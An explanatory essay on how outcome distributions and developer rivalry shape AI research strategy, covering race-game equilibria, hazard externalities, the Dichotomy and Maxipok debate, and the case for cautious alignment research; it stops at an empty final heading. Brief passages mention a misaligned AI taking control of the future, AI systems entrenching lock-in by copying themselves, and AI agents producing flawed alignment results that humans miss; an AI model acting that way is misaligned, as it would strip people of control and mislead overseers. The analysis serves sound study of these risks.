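# How the shape of AI outcomes and rivalry between developers affect the choice of research strategy

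## The choice a developer faces

An AI developer, meaning a company or research group that builds AI systems, has limited researchers, computing power and time. It must decide how much of these to spend on making its systems more capable, how much on making them safe, and how fast to go. It must also choose which lines of research to fund before anyone knows which will work. The best choice depends on how the possible results are spread out and on what other developers do. Economists worked out much of the mathematics in the 1970s and 1980s for firms racing to a patent, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds on that work to model competing AI companies. AI brings two complications. A catastrophe at one developer could ruin all the others, and some writers hold that the value of the future will fall into one of two far-apart clusters, a claim known as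 Dichotomy.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta launched twelve large models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to sell AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) for every kind of office work. Anthropic expects revenue of $53 billion this year and OpenAI expects $35 billion, though the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. No model leads for long, and TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old.

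### Dividing compute, people and time

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest of these resources to count. It means chips, data centres and the electricity that runs them. In Gan's model a developer can put compute to three uses: serving customers, capability research (training stronger models) and safety research (making models less likely to cause harm). All three draw on the same chips, so the shares must add up to one:

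customers + capability + safety = 1

A developer at what Gan calls full speed puts 50 percent into capability and 5 percent into safety, which leaves 45 percent for customers. To double its safety share, it would have to take five percentage points from capability or customers. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not as estimates of any company's budget.

Real budgets are harder to divide into safety and capability spending. The research institute Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending in 2025 at $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion on compute for research and development, $2.7 billion on compute for customers and $2.9 billion on staff. That breakdown has no separate line for safety, and it is not obvious where to draw one. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Anthropic argues in its share prospectus that it has to make AI more powerful in order to make it safer.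 If that is right, some capability spending is also safety spending. But the prospectus also warns that more powerful AI is more likely to act in unexpected or dangerous ways, so the same spending may reduce some risks and increase others. Gan's split is therefore a simplification, but developers still face the basic constraint that a chip running one experiment cannot run another at the same time.

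A developer's speed depends partly on its budget and partly on separate decisions. In Gan's scenario, a developer that cuts its capability share from 50 to 25 percent reaches the end of the modelled period in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is short because installed compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the developer does, so a slower developer does its later work with more chips. A company can also slow down without changing its budget by postponing a training run. Anthropic has done this over security concerns, according to its prospectus, as reported in The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) leaves out the budget and models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing at full speed).

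### Research programmes as spreads of results

A *research programme* is a line of work that a developer can fund, such as refining a training method that already works or trying a design that nobody has tested at scale. Developers at the frontier spend heavily on finding out which programmes work. Epoch AI found that the final training run, which produces the finished model, uses only a small share of research compute at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. It attributes OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments to the many plausible directions open to a frontier company. A company further back can see what worked for the leaders and avoid much of that spending.

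Nobody knows in advance what a research programme will produce, so it is natural to describe the programme by its possible results and how likely each one is. Economists describe research in general the same way. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) treats a firm's mix of projects and the intensity of its experiments as producing a probability distribution over discovery times. The quality of a developer's discoveries can be treated the same way.

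Comparing programmes requires a few terms from decision theory. An *outcome* is the combined result of everyone's choices and chance, such as "developer A finishes first and no accident occurs". A *payoff* is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the party choosing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two rival countries, in which a country gets a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is 0.4, the loser gets 0.6.

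The *expected value* of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. A programme with a one-in-four chance of scoring 80 and a three-in-four chance of scoring 40 has an expected value of 20 + 30 = 50, though it never scores 50. *Variance* measures how widely results spread around the expected value. It is the average of their squared distances from that value, again weighted by probability. Here the distances are 30 and 10, so the variance is ¼ × 900 + ¾ × 100 = 300. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the scores, so here it is about 17 points.

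### Steady and long shot

A developer might choose between two programmes that cost the same, run for the same time, and each produce a system with a quality score. The score for *steady* has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The score for *long shot* has the same mean but a standard deviation of 20, which makes its variance sixteen times as large (400 against 25). If the scores are normally distributed, *steady* scores between 45 and 55 about two times in three, and *long shot* scores between 30 and 70 equally often.

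Suppose a developer values every point of quality equally, so that going from 30 to 31 is worth as much to it as going from 70 to 71. Its payoff is then a + b × quality, for some fixed numbers a and b. Steady and long shot both have a mean quality of 50, so each has an expected payoff of a + b × 50. The developer is therefore indifferent between them, and this holds for any standard deviations and any shapes of distribution, as long as the means are equal.

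Any preference between the two must come from a payoff rule that does not treat all points alike, or from rivals. Small, ordinary changes are enough to create one. Suppose the developer already owns a system of quality 50 and can keep using it if the research disappoints. A score of 30 then leaves it no worse off, while a score of 70 is still worth 70, so long shot is much better. Suppose instead that its customers need a quality of 50 and will pay nothing for more. Scores above 50 then add nothing to its payoff, but low scores still reduce it, so steady is better. Or suppose the developer cares only about beating a rival whose score it already knows. The better choice then depends on whether that score is above or below 50.

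| What the developer gains from | Steady | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Every point of quality, equally | 50 | 50 |
| The better of the new system and an old one of quality 50 | 52 | 58 |
| Points up to 50, nothing beyond | 48 | 42 |
| Beating a rival that scored 60 | 2% chance | 31% chance |
| Beating a rival that scored 40 | 98% chance | 69% chance |

(The top three rows give expected payoffs in points, and all rows below the first assume bell curves.)

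The developer in the table switches from one programme to the other when the reward changes, even though its attitude to risk stays the same. A choice between long shots and steady work therefore need not reflect boldness or caution. An observer who sees a company fund a string of wild projects cannot tell from that alone whether its managers enjoy gambling or have noticed that the company loses little when a project fails.

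### Danger, and the choices of others

Besides being uncertain in quality, a programme may end in disaster. The usual measure of that risk is the *hazard*, the rate at which a catastrophe arrives given that it has not happened yet. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month. Over a year this adds up to 0.12, but the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent (1 − e^−0.12), because each month's hazard applies only to the cases in which no catastrophe has happened yet. The gap grows as the hazard adds up. Over ten years the same rate adds up to 1.2, while the probability is about 70 percent.

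An *externality* is a harm or benefit that one party's choice brings to others and that does not enter its own payoff. When somebody uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim is harmed, but the developer may bear little of that harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this example and concludes that companies may have too little reason to invest in preventing such harms. Externalities also arise between developers. Anthropic has told investors that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its business, even if its own models were not involved, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless developer would bear only some of the harm from such an incident, and its competitors would bear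 the rest. Gan calls the part of the danger from speed that falls on others the *hazard externality*.

When a developer's payoff depends on what others do, it cannot pick its best option in isolation. The standard tool for analysing such choices is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives an example with two developers, each of which always plays safe or always plays unsafe. If both play safe, each gets 59. An unsafe developer gets 121.6 against a safe one and 68 against another unsafe one, but it risks losing everything. A safe developer facing an unsafe one gets 5.4.

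At a 30 percent risk, the unsafe payoffs fall to about 85 against a safe rival and about 48 against an unsafe one. If both developers play safe, either can raise its payoff from 59 to about 85 by switching. If both play unsafe, neither gains by switching, because playing safe alone would bring only 5.4. Both playing unsafe is therefore the only equilibrium, the outcome where self-interested choices are expected to settle, even though each developer gets about 48 there and would get 59 if both played safe. Above a risk of roughly 52 percent, both playing safe is also an equilibrium, and above roughly 92 percent it is the only one.

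### World value, private payoff and rank

Discussions of AI competition often conflate three questions: how good an outcome is for the world, what the developer gains from it, and whether the developer finishes ahead of others. An outcome can be good by one of these measures and bad by another.

*World value* is what an outcome is worth to everyone it affects, including people who own no shares and buy no products. *Private payoff* is what it is worth to the developer. The 59 and the 48 in the race above are private payoffs, so they count only the two players. Economic models often use a measure somewhere in between, so it helps to know which one a model uses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) tracks industry profit and a broader "market welfare", which adds the benefit to consumers but does not directly count the harm that safety accidents do to them. Gan compares racing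 with the pace that would be best for all the developers jointly, and points out that this pace is not the social optimum because it leaves out consumers' gains and losses beyond the developers' own stakes. If a result from this kind of model is that an industry goes too fast, it usually means too fast for the industry's own good. The best pace for the world may be slower still, or faster if the products are valuable enough.

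A company may take on some responsibility for world value, but its private payoff remains a separate quantity. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this legal form requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The requirement to balance these interests implies that they can conflict.

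*Rank* is a developer's place in the order of finish, and it matters to the developer to the extent that the payoff rule rewards it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* represents this reward with a number, W. At W = 0 the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, and at W = 1 the loser gets nothing (winner-take-all). Fudenberg and Koh make the reward gradual by having each firm's profit rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, so the size of a lead matters as well as who holds it. For the world, rank matters only if the developers would do different things with the lead or take different risks to get it.

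Suppose two developers each release their next system three months earlier by cutting safety testing. Their ranking doesn't change, but each earns revenue a little sooner, so private payoffs may rise slightly. World value may well fall if the lost testing would have caught something serious. Each developer still had a reason to release earlier, because it would have fallen behind if only the other had done so.

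Conversely, safety measures may be good for the world but bad for a developer's rank. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus, quoted by TechCentral.ie, that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" without similar constraints. The effect on its private payoff could go either way, because the measures reduce sales but also prevent accidents that would cost more. Rank can also drive the choice of research programme. On Mowshowitz's (2026) reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core plan is to have AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, and it claims that its business will lose to rivals if that fails. This gives the company a reason to fund the programme whether or not it benefits the world.

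## What two-peaked outcomes are, and whether AI has them

Many people who think about advanced AI expect it to turn out either very well or very badly. That is, they expect a *bimodal* (two-peaked) distribution of outcomes. A peak, or mode, is a value more likely than the values just around it, and statisticians call a distribution with two peaks bimodal however shallow the dip between them. Arguments about AI usually depend on the stronger claim that most of the probability lies in two separate clusters, with little in between.

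Mixing two kinds of result does not always produce two peaks. Suppose a research programme has an even chance of working, and the system scores around 60 for quality if it works and around 40 if it fails. If the scores in each case follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the combined distribution has two clear peaks. If the standard deviation is 12, the curves overlap so much that they merge into one hump. Two equally likely bell curves of the same width have separate peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Distributions with different numbers of peaks can have the same mean and standard deviation. A programme that scores exactly 40 or exactly 60, with equal chances, has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and a single bell curve can have the same mean and standard deviation.

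### Value, payoff and opinion

In discussions of AI, "bimodal" may describe the value of the future, a developer's payoff or the spread of people's opinions. The value of the future is bimodal if the future will probably be either close to worthless or close to the best achievable. A developer's payoff is bimodal if the developer will probably either win a large prize or get almost nothing. A winner-take-all race makes payoffs bimodal even when the world would be equally well off whoever won.

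Opinion is bimodal if most people put the chance of disaster near zero or near one. Suppose a hundred experts all put it at 50 percent, and all think the future will be near-worthless after a disaster and near-perfect otherwise. Their opinions have a single peak, but each of them expects a bimodal future. If instead half the experts say 1 percent and half say 99 percent, opinion has two peaks, but each expert puts almost all the probability on one kind of outcome. A polarised survey is therefore evidence of disagreement, but it does not show that the future itself has two peaks.

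### How the scale changes the picture

Even the two peaks in a survey may come from how the chart is drawn. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 90 percent has about 2.2, and 99 percent has about 4.6. Log-odds suit beliefs about rare or nearly certain events, because moving from 99 to 99.9 percent takes much more evidence than moving from 50 to 50.9 percent.

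Suppose people's log-odds of an AI disaster follow a single bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3. About 23 percent of people would then give a probability below 10 percent, another 23 percent would give one above 90 percent, and only about 5 percent would give one between 45 and 55 percent. A bar chart of these probabilities would have a tall bar at each end, as if people were split into two opposing camps, even though the same answers plotted as log-odds form one broad hump. When the curve is centred on zero, any standard deviation above about 1.4 produces two peaks on the probability scale.

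The scale matters as much for value. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* (OscarD, 2024) plots distributions of the future's value on a nearly logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up about the same space. The axis uses arcsinh(V) because real logarithms are undefined for zero and negative values. This function is close to V near zero and grows like a logarithm farther out in both directions.

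Three equally likely kinds of future, with values around 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000, would form three evenly spaced peaks on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the lower two would merge at the left-hand edge, leaving two peaks. Expected value is an average of the values themselves, not their logarithms, so moving one percentage point of probability from the lowest group to the middle one adds about 10, while moving it from the middle group to the highest adds about 10,000. Someone who looked only at the logarithmic plot might think the two moves equally useful.

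OscarD uses his drawings to explain why people who care about the long-term future choose different priorities. Those who see a serious chance of futures worse than nothing want to prevent them. Those who think good futures vary enormously may want to turn moderately good ones into extremely good ones. Those who expect either extinction or a moderately good future, and think the extremes nearly impossible, put preventing extinction first. He had found no strong arguments for any particular shape, and he had the impression that people rely mostly on intuition.

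### Dichotomy and Maxipok

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that advanced technology could let a vast number of people live happily across the reachable universe, so every year of delay is an enormous loss. But he concluded that standard utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should put safety ahead of speed and maximise the probability that humanity eventually settles space. He has also proposed a rule of thumb, *Maxipok*, that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

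An *existential catastrophe* is either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Humans could survive one. For example, an AI with the wrong goals might take control of the future but keep some people alive, much as people now conserve giant pandas.

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) objected that Bostrom had shown the importance of humanity's long-term potential but not that reducing existential risk is the best way to increase it, since many other actions might affect it too. Bostrom's defenders need a reason to set those actions aside. Bostrom had hinted at one when he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall into two distinct groups, very good and very bad.

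William MacAskill and Guive Assadi named this claim *Dichotomy* and examined it in *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026. Under Dichotomy, the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe has a very strongly bimodal distribution across possible futures. One cluster is at low or near-zero value, another is at high value, and there is little probability between them. Dichotomy also requires that this holds whatever anyone does, so no action can move the future outside the two clusters.

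The step from Dichotomy to Maxipok needs two more assumptions, which Forethought grants. People must be able to meaningfully change the probability of the low cluster, and differences within a cluster must be very small compared with the gap between clusters. An action can then do a great deal of good only by moving probability from the low cluster to the high one. Forethought also restates Maxipok as a claim that can be true or false. It says that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. "Near-best" might mean 90 percent of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88 percent.

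### Existential impact and trajectory impact

To compare the two ways of improving the future, Forethought splits the value of an action into two parts:

ΔEVx = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

- x is the action under consideration, and b is a baseline action, in which one simply wastes the time or money.
- ΔEVx is the expected value that x adds compared with b.
- Px and Pb are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe under x and under b.
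- Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future under x and under b, given that no existential catastrophe happens.

The term (Px − Pb)Kb is the action's *existential impact*, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The term Px(Kx − Kb) is its *trajectory impact*, the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. A future with a catastrophe has zero value in the formula, so the expected value of the future is PxKx under the action and PbKb under the baseline. Subtracting the second from the first, then adding and subtracting PxKb, gives the two terms.

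Forethought applies the split to an imaginary choice about world government. Small terrorist groups have gained the ability to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 percent. A strong world government would reduce the risk to zero. It would also bring permanent authoritarian control and less moral and cultural diversity, which would make the future 5 percent less valuable at all later times. If the future without it is worth 1 provided that humanity survives, then Pb = 0.99, Kb = 1, Px = 1 and Kx = 0.95:

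existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01

trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

net change = −0.04

Someone following Maxipok would form the government, even though doing so lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. Because the government would make the future 5 percent less valuable, it would be worth forming only if it removed a risk of more than 5 percent. If Dichotomy were true, this case could not arise, because no action could leave the future 5 percent below the high cluster.

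Because the formula gives every catastrophe the same value, it has no term for making a catastrophe less bad. People who fear futures full of suffering would need to add a third term, equal to the probability of catastrophe under the action multiplied by how much less bad the action makes it.

### Would surviving civilisations converge?

Bostrom himself expected two clusters because extinction is all-or-nothing and because sufficiently good civilisations might all approach the best path over time. On Forethought's reading, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value would eventually achieve about 90 percent. The paper compares this to an object passing a planet, which either is captured by the planet's gravity or escapes.

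Forethought's main counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. Such a dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. No rival could outcompete the dictator, so cultural evolution would not force a particular result either. Even without a dictator, future people might misjudge what is good, put their own interests first, or be constrained by decisions made long before.

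A more economic argument for convergence starts from how people spend money as they get richer. Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral aims. Each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while each extra unit of y adds about as much as the one before. For example, let f(x) be 100 times the natural logarithm of x and let g(y) be y. The person then spends the first 100 units on himself, because they bring him more satisfaction than moral spending would, and the rest on moral aims. With 1,000 units he gives 90 percent to moral aims, and with a million units 99.99 percent. If future people are extremely rich, even a weak wish to do good could lead them to spend nearly all their resources on moral aims.

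This would explain why people spend without limit on *some* moral aim, but it would not make them agree on which one. Forethought points out that they might build endless temples to a favoured god. Some selfish wishes also have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible. Others are limited for each person but unlimited for a group. Someone who wants to be the richest is satisfied once he is, but if many people want this, they can compete for ever.

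### Is there a ceiling on how good the future can be?

Dichotomy would also hold if near-best futures were easy to reach, which they would be if value had a low ceiling. In one theory with such a ceiling, the value of an outcome is V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ), where each v is one individual's wellbeing and f rises towards a limit, so adding more wellbeing makes little difference once the total is high.

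Common sense gives this some support. Forethought describes a utopia of a hundred billion very happy people, free and at peace on an Earth whose natural environment has recovered. Hardly anyone would trade a guarantee of that future for a 0.1 percent chance of a better one and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. But refusing this gamble, however good the better future is, implies only that the value of a future has a ceiling, which could be as high as a thousand times the value of the utopia.

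Forethought adds that the ceiling has to lie within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it, but high enough that the world is not close to it already, or a long future would add little. If there is a ceiling, the value of present actions also depends on how good things are elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. If the universe already contains a great deal of wellbeing, anything humanity adds is a small change to the total, and value rises almost linearly over a small change. Believing in a ceiling should then make little difference to how people act.

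Negative value is a bigger problem for Dichotomy. Suppose a solar system is full of beings in agony, and a machine might painlessly end their civilisation but might instead create ten times as many of them. If ten times as many sufferers is ten times as bad, one should use the machine only if the chance of creating more sufferers is below 10 percent. Forethought finds that plausible and concludes that badness has no lower limit. If so, very bad futures spread out over a wide range instead of clustering near zero, and making them less bad could be extremely valuable. Survival might even have negative expected value, because a small chance that somebody fills the roughly 10²² reachable star systems with suffering could outweigh all the good that is possible if value has a low upper limit. Followers of Maxipok would probably reject an argument for Dichotomy that made extinction desirable.

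### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Even without convergence or a ceiling, futures could form two clusters if the best way of using matter and energy produced vastly more value than almost any other likely way. Forethought calls this hypothesis *extremity of the best*. For instance, if pleasure is what matters, the best use might be to build the hardware that generates the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that built this hardware everywhere would have an enormously valuable future, and any other future would be close to worthless by comparison.

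The exact version of the hypothesis concerns the likely uses of resources that do some good, excluding those that are nearly as efficient as the best. It holds that these uses produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources as the best ones do. Almost every possible arrangement of atoms is worthless, but General Motors produces cars even though most arrangements of atoms are not cars. The hypothesis therefore covers only likely uses, which depend on what future people will probably try to make.

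Forethought finds evidence both for and against the idea that some experiences are far more intense than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same, which would make extreme values rarer. Both could be true, because pleasure could level off within one kind of experience and still differ greatly between kinds.

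People's choices count somewhat against the hypothesis. Most people would rather have ten years as good as the best moments of their lives than three days of the best possible experience with the rest of the ten years neutral. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so this choice suggests they don't think the best possible experience is more than 1,200 times as good as the best they have known. But they may be unable to imagine it, and human brains did not evolve for happiness. Forethought remains agnostic, which seems right given how little evidence there is about minds unlike human ones.

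### Divided resources and uncertainty

One of Forethought's two objections to Dichotomy in general is that different groups may control different parts of the future. Suppose the best use of resources is a thousand times as good as any other, and groups committed to it control a share s of resources. The value of the future, as a fraction of the best possible, is then s + (1 − s)/1,000, which is about 30 percent if s is 30 percent. Since s can take any value, the future's value can fall anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum. The same applies to a single person who divides a budget between moral and selfish spending.

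The objection is strongest when there are only a few groups. If 10,000 equal groups each had an independent 30 percent chance of choosing the best use, the share that chose it would almost always be within one or two percentage points of 30. Extinction would form one cluster and survival another, centred on 30 percent. But people could still move the second cluster, so this would not be Dichotomy. Raising each group's chance from 30 to 33 percent would make surviving futures a tenth more valuable without making extinction any less likely.

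Forethought's other objection is that uncertainty about the distribution counts against Dichotomy. Someone who thinks a two-peaked distribution and an even spread from 0 to 100 are equally likely should average the two. The even spread puts 80 percent of the probability between 10 and 90, so the average puts about 40 percent there, which is far too much for Dichotomy to be true.

The averaging fails if the stakes are much higher on the two-peaked view. If its best futures were worth 100,000 instead of 100, everything from 0 to 100 would count as near zero, and the average would have two peaks. Forethought replies that a ceiling on value gives no reason to expect higher stakes. The view that the best uses are far better than the rest does give a reason, on some ways of comparing moral theories, but the same reasoning leads to absurd results. Anyone who takes seriously the view that the best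 uses are a thousand times better should also give some credence to their being a hundred thousand or ten billion times better. Unless credence falls as fast as the multiples rise, the most extreme theory dominates and the expected value has no finite limit. This is a reason not to let high-stakes theories dominate, but it doesn't supply an accepted alternative way to compare theories.

### A weaker Dichotomy

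In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*), Owen Cotton-Barratt objects that Forethought criticises too strong a position. He calls Maxipok a heuristic, which will sometimes give the wrong answer, so one bad result does not refute it. He thinks it should be judged on how often it gives good answers compared with alternative rules. He also doubts that Bostrom would have accepted the strict form of Dichotomy when he wrote about Maxipok.

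Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker form more plausible. It concerns *lock-in*, when a set of values or institutions, or a division of power, becomes effectively permanent. He suggests that most lock-ins that would predictably take the future away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise have been. They would therefore count as existential catastrophes, which anyone following Maxipok would already try to avoid. He accepts that an even split of the universe between a good civilisation and a useless one would be an exception.

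The world-government case looks different on this view. Suppose the government had a 6 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny with a tenth of the value, instead of making every future 5 percent worse. The expected loss is still about 5 percent (0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054). But the tyranny now counts as an existential catastrophe, so forming the government raises the total risk from 1 to 6 percent, and Maxipok gives the right answer. Whether the rule is a good guide therefore depends on whether the dangers of lock-in are mild and likely or severe and unlikely. Neither Forethought nor Cotton-Barratt has data on that.

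### The case for middling AI outcomes

*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* starts from a simplified story about AI that is common on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. In this story, somebody soon builds an extremely powerful AI. If they have solved the *alignment problem*, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, the result is close to utopia, and if they haven't, everyone dies. The story reduces the future to the probability of disaster, known as p(doom), and the time left before that AI arrives.

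The essay gives four reasons to expect an outcome more like the present, with compromise among many parties. AI may improve gradually, so that weaker systems change the world and make it more resilient before any system could permanently disempower humanity. AI abilities may be uneven, so that systems outdo every human mathematician but not every human politician. Alignment may be fairly easy, but people may choose not to use it for the most ambitious moral projects, such as having AI work out what humanity would want on full reflection and then carry it out. And people may be able to trade with AI systems instead of fighting them.

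Of these reasons, gradual progress and easy alignment make disaster less likely, but they do not by themselves make middling outcomes more likely, since a slow and orderly transition could still end in a permanent tyranny or in something close to utopia. Trade and modest moral ambitions do point to middling futures, because they leave several parties with different aims in control of some resources. This is Forethought's argument about divided resources, and it fails if one developer or one AI system takes everything. The number of independent parties that still hold power after the transition therefore seems to matter more than how fast AI improves. The author calls his list quick and dirty, and it is best read as reasons to doubt the two-peaked story.

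### What to do if there are two peaks, or nearly two

A developer that cares about world value and accepts Dichotomy can compare research programmes by a single number, the probability of reaching the high cluster. Making good futures slightly better is not worth its time. It still has to find out which programmes raise that probability. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* complained that nobody knows whether slowing AI down or pressing on would reduce the danger more. Two-peaked outcomes do not by themselves favour cautious programmes over long shots.

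The value of averting a disaster also depends on what happens instead. In a reply to OscarD, Vasco Grilo argued that preventing near-term extinction mostly shifts probability to futures only slightly better than extinction, not to enormously valuable ones. OscarD thought it more natural to assume that the probability spreads evenly over all the other futures. If Grilo is right, the formula overestimates existential impact, because it assigns every rescued future the average value of futures without a catastrophe.

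If the distribution has two peaks but substantial probability between them, both terms of the formula matter. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90 percent and the average future without one is worth 40 percent as much as the best possible future. The expected value is then 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Removing all the risk would raise it to 0.40, while raising the average to 50 percent would raise it to 0.45. This shows how much room there is for each kind of improvement, but not which is easier to achieve.

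Improving the average is worthwhile only if the improvement lasts. Forethought thinks that a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since they can copy themselves, keep backups and check that their goals have not changed. Groups that settle distant star systems might also be able to defend them against much stronger attackers. Forethought therefore wants people to postpone some irreversible decisions, spread control over powerful AI among several countries and companies, and decide carefully how to treat digital beings. It proposes this work in addition to reducing existential risk, which remains just as valuable in absolute terms. Cotton-Barratt agrees that such suggestions are useful but notes that Forethought does not argue that they would do better in expectation than following Maxipok. They may also be harder to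 agree on, because rival governments can all want to avoid extinction while disagreeing about which values should become permanent.

The shape of the distribution also affects what developers have to fear from each other. If every surviving civilisation ended up near the best possible society, it would not matter who built the most powerful AI first, as long as nobody caused a catastrophe. But if the winner's values shape the society that follows, a developer may accept some risk of catastrophe in order to win. For example, a developer might value the future at 100 if it wins, 80 if its rival wins and 0 after a catastrophe. If the rival's victory would carry a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, its expected value to the developer is 0.95 × 80 = 76. The developer would therefore prefer its own victory at any risk below 24 percent, and a rival with the reverse preferences would accept the same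 risk to stop it.

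## Caution or long shots when only success counts

A developer that has no rivals, accepts Dichotomy and cares about world value should fund whatever research is most likely to reach the good cluster. Caution gives the best chance of this only if the developer can already expect to succeed. A developer that expects to fail usually does better with long shots.

### The argument for caution

Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues for an approach that also goes by the name *philosophical conservatism*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people at almost any intellectual task. The argument has four steps:

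1. Somebody will eventually build AGI, and the result will almost certainly be either an enormous benefit or an existential catastrophe.
2. Researchers who judge a method of aligning AGI can make two mistakes. They can reject a method that would have worked (a *false negative*) or trust one that will fail (a *false positive*).
3. A false negative delays the benefits of safe AGI, which costs comparatively little. A false positive leads to unsafe AGI, which costs almost everything.
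4. Researchers should therefore, all else equal, accept more false negatives in order to have fewer false positives.

This means spending less time on ideas that seem unlikely to work, keeping designs simple and assuming as little as possible. Where researchers have to assume something nobody can check, Worley wants them to choose the assumption that does the least damage if it is wrong. For example, they should not count on an AGI discovering objective moral truths, because if there are none, the AGI might settle on an arbitrary rule and override what people want.

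Unlikely ideas produce more false positives. For example, a safety test might pass every method that works and 5 percent of those that don't. If a method had a 50 percent chance of working before the test, passing raises that to about 95 percent. If it had a 5 percent chance, passing raises it to only 51 percent, so almost half of such long shots that pass would still fail in use.

Real tests may be much worse than this. If the test passed 20 percent of failing methods instead of 5, a long shot that passed it would have only a 21 percent chance of working. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two ways in which a plan to have AI agents do alignment research could fail. The agents and their human colleagues might find no solution and know it, in which case the developer can still hold back its next system. Or they might produce convincing results with serious errors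 that neither humans nor agents notice, and the developer would go ahead with false confidence. The paper argues that the second failure is likely because alignment involves many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

### The price of waiting

The third step of Worley's argument rests on the assumption that researchers who reject a good method will get another chance. If they won't, a false negative can be as harmful as a false positive, because both lead to the bad cluster. The case for caution therefore requires that researchers can wait, as well as that outcomes have two peaks.

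Suppose a method has a 50 percent chance of working now and would have a 99 percent chance after several more years of research. A developer that is sure to last that long should wait. But it might run out of money first, or a careless outsider might launch an unsafe system. If the developer has only a 40 percent chance of finishing the work, waiting gives it about a 40 percent chance of success (0.4 × 0.99), so it should use the unfinished method, which has a 50 percent chance. Waiting is better only if the chance of finishing is above about 51 percent.

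The words "all else equal" in the fourth step exclude cases like this, but they also exclude many real decisions. One of Worley's own examples, whether researchers should assume that an AGI will have a mind, shows the problem. Methods that deal only with its algorithms and behaviour should work whether or not it has a mind, while methods that engage with its thoughts and perceptions would fail if it had none. Assuming that it has no mind therefore carries less risk of a false positive.

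Worley nevertheless recommends the opposite assumption because of what the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls *Goodhart's curse*. When people select strongly for a measure of what they want, the results tend to score well on the measure but badly on what they wanted. In colonial Hanoi, for example, officials paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Worley thinks that researchers who adjust an AGI's algorithms until it looks aligned would run into the same problem. He concludes that the safer assumption leaves almost no chance of success, so researchers must accept the riskier one.

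Methods aimed at an AGI's mind would probably not escape Goodhart's curse, since researchers would presumably also choose those by how well they seemed to work. But Worley is right to compare the overall chances of success. Minimising false positives is useful only when it raises the chance of success, since a researcher who never trusts any method will avoid all false positives but never succeed.

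### The success threshold

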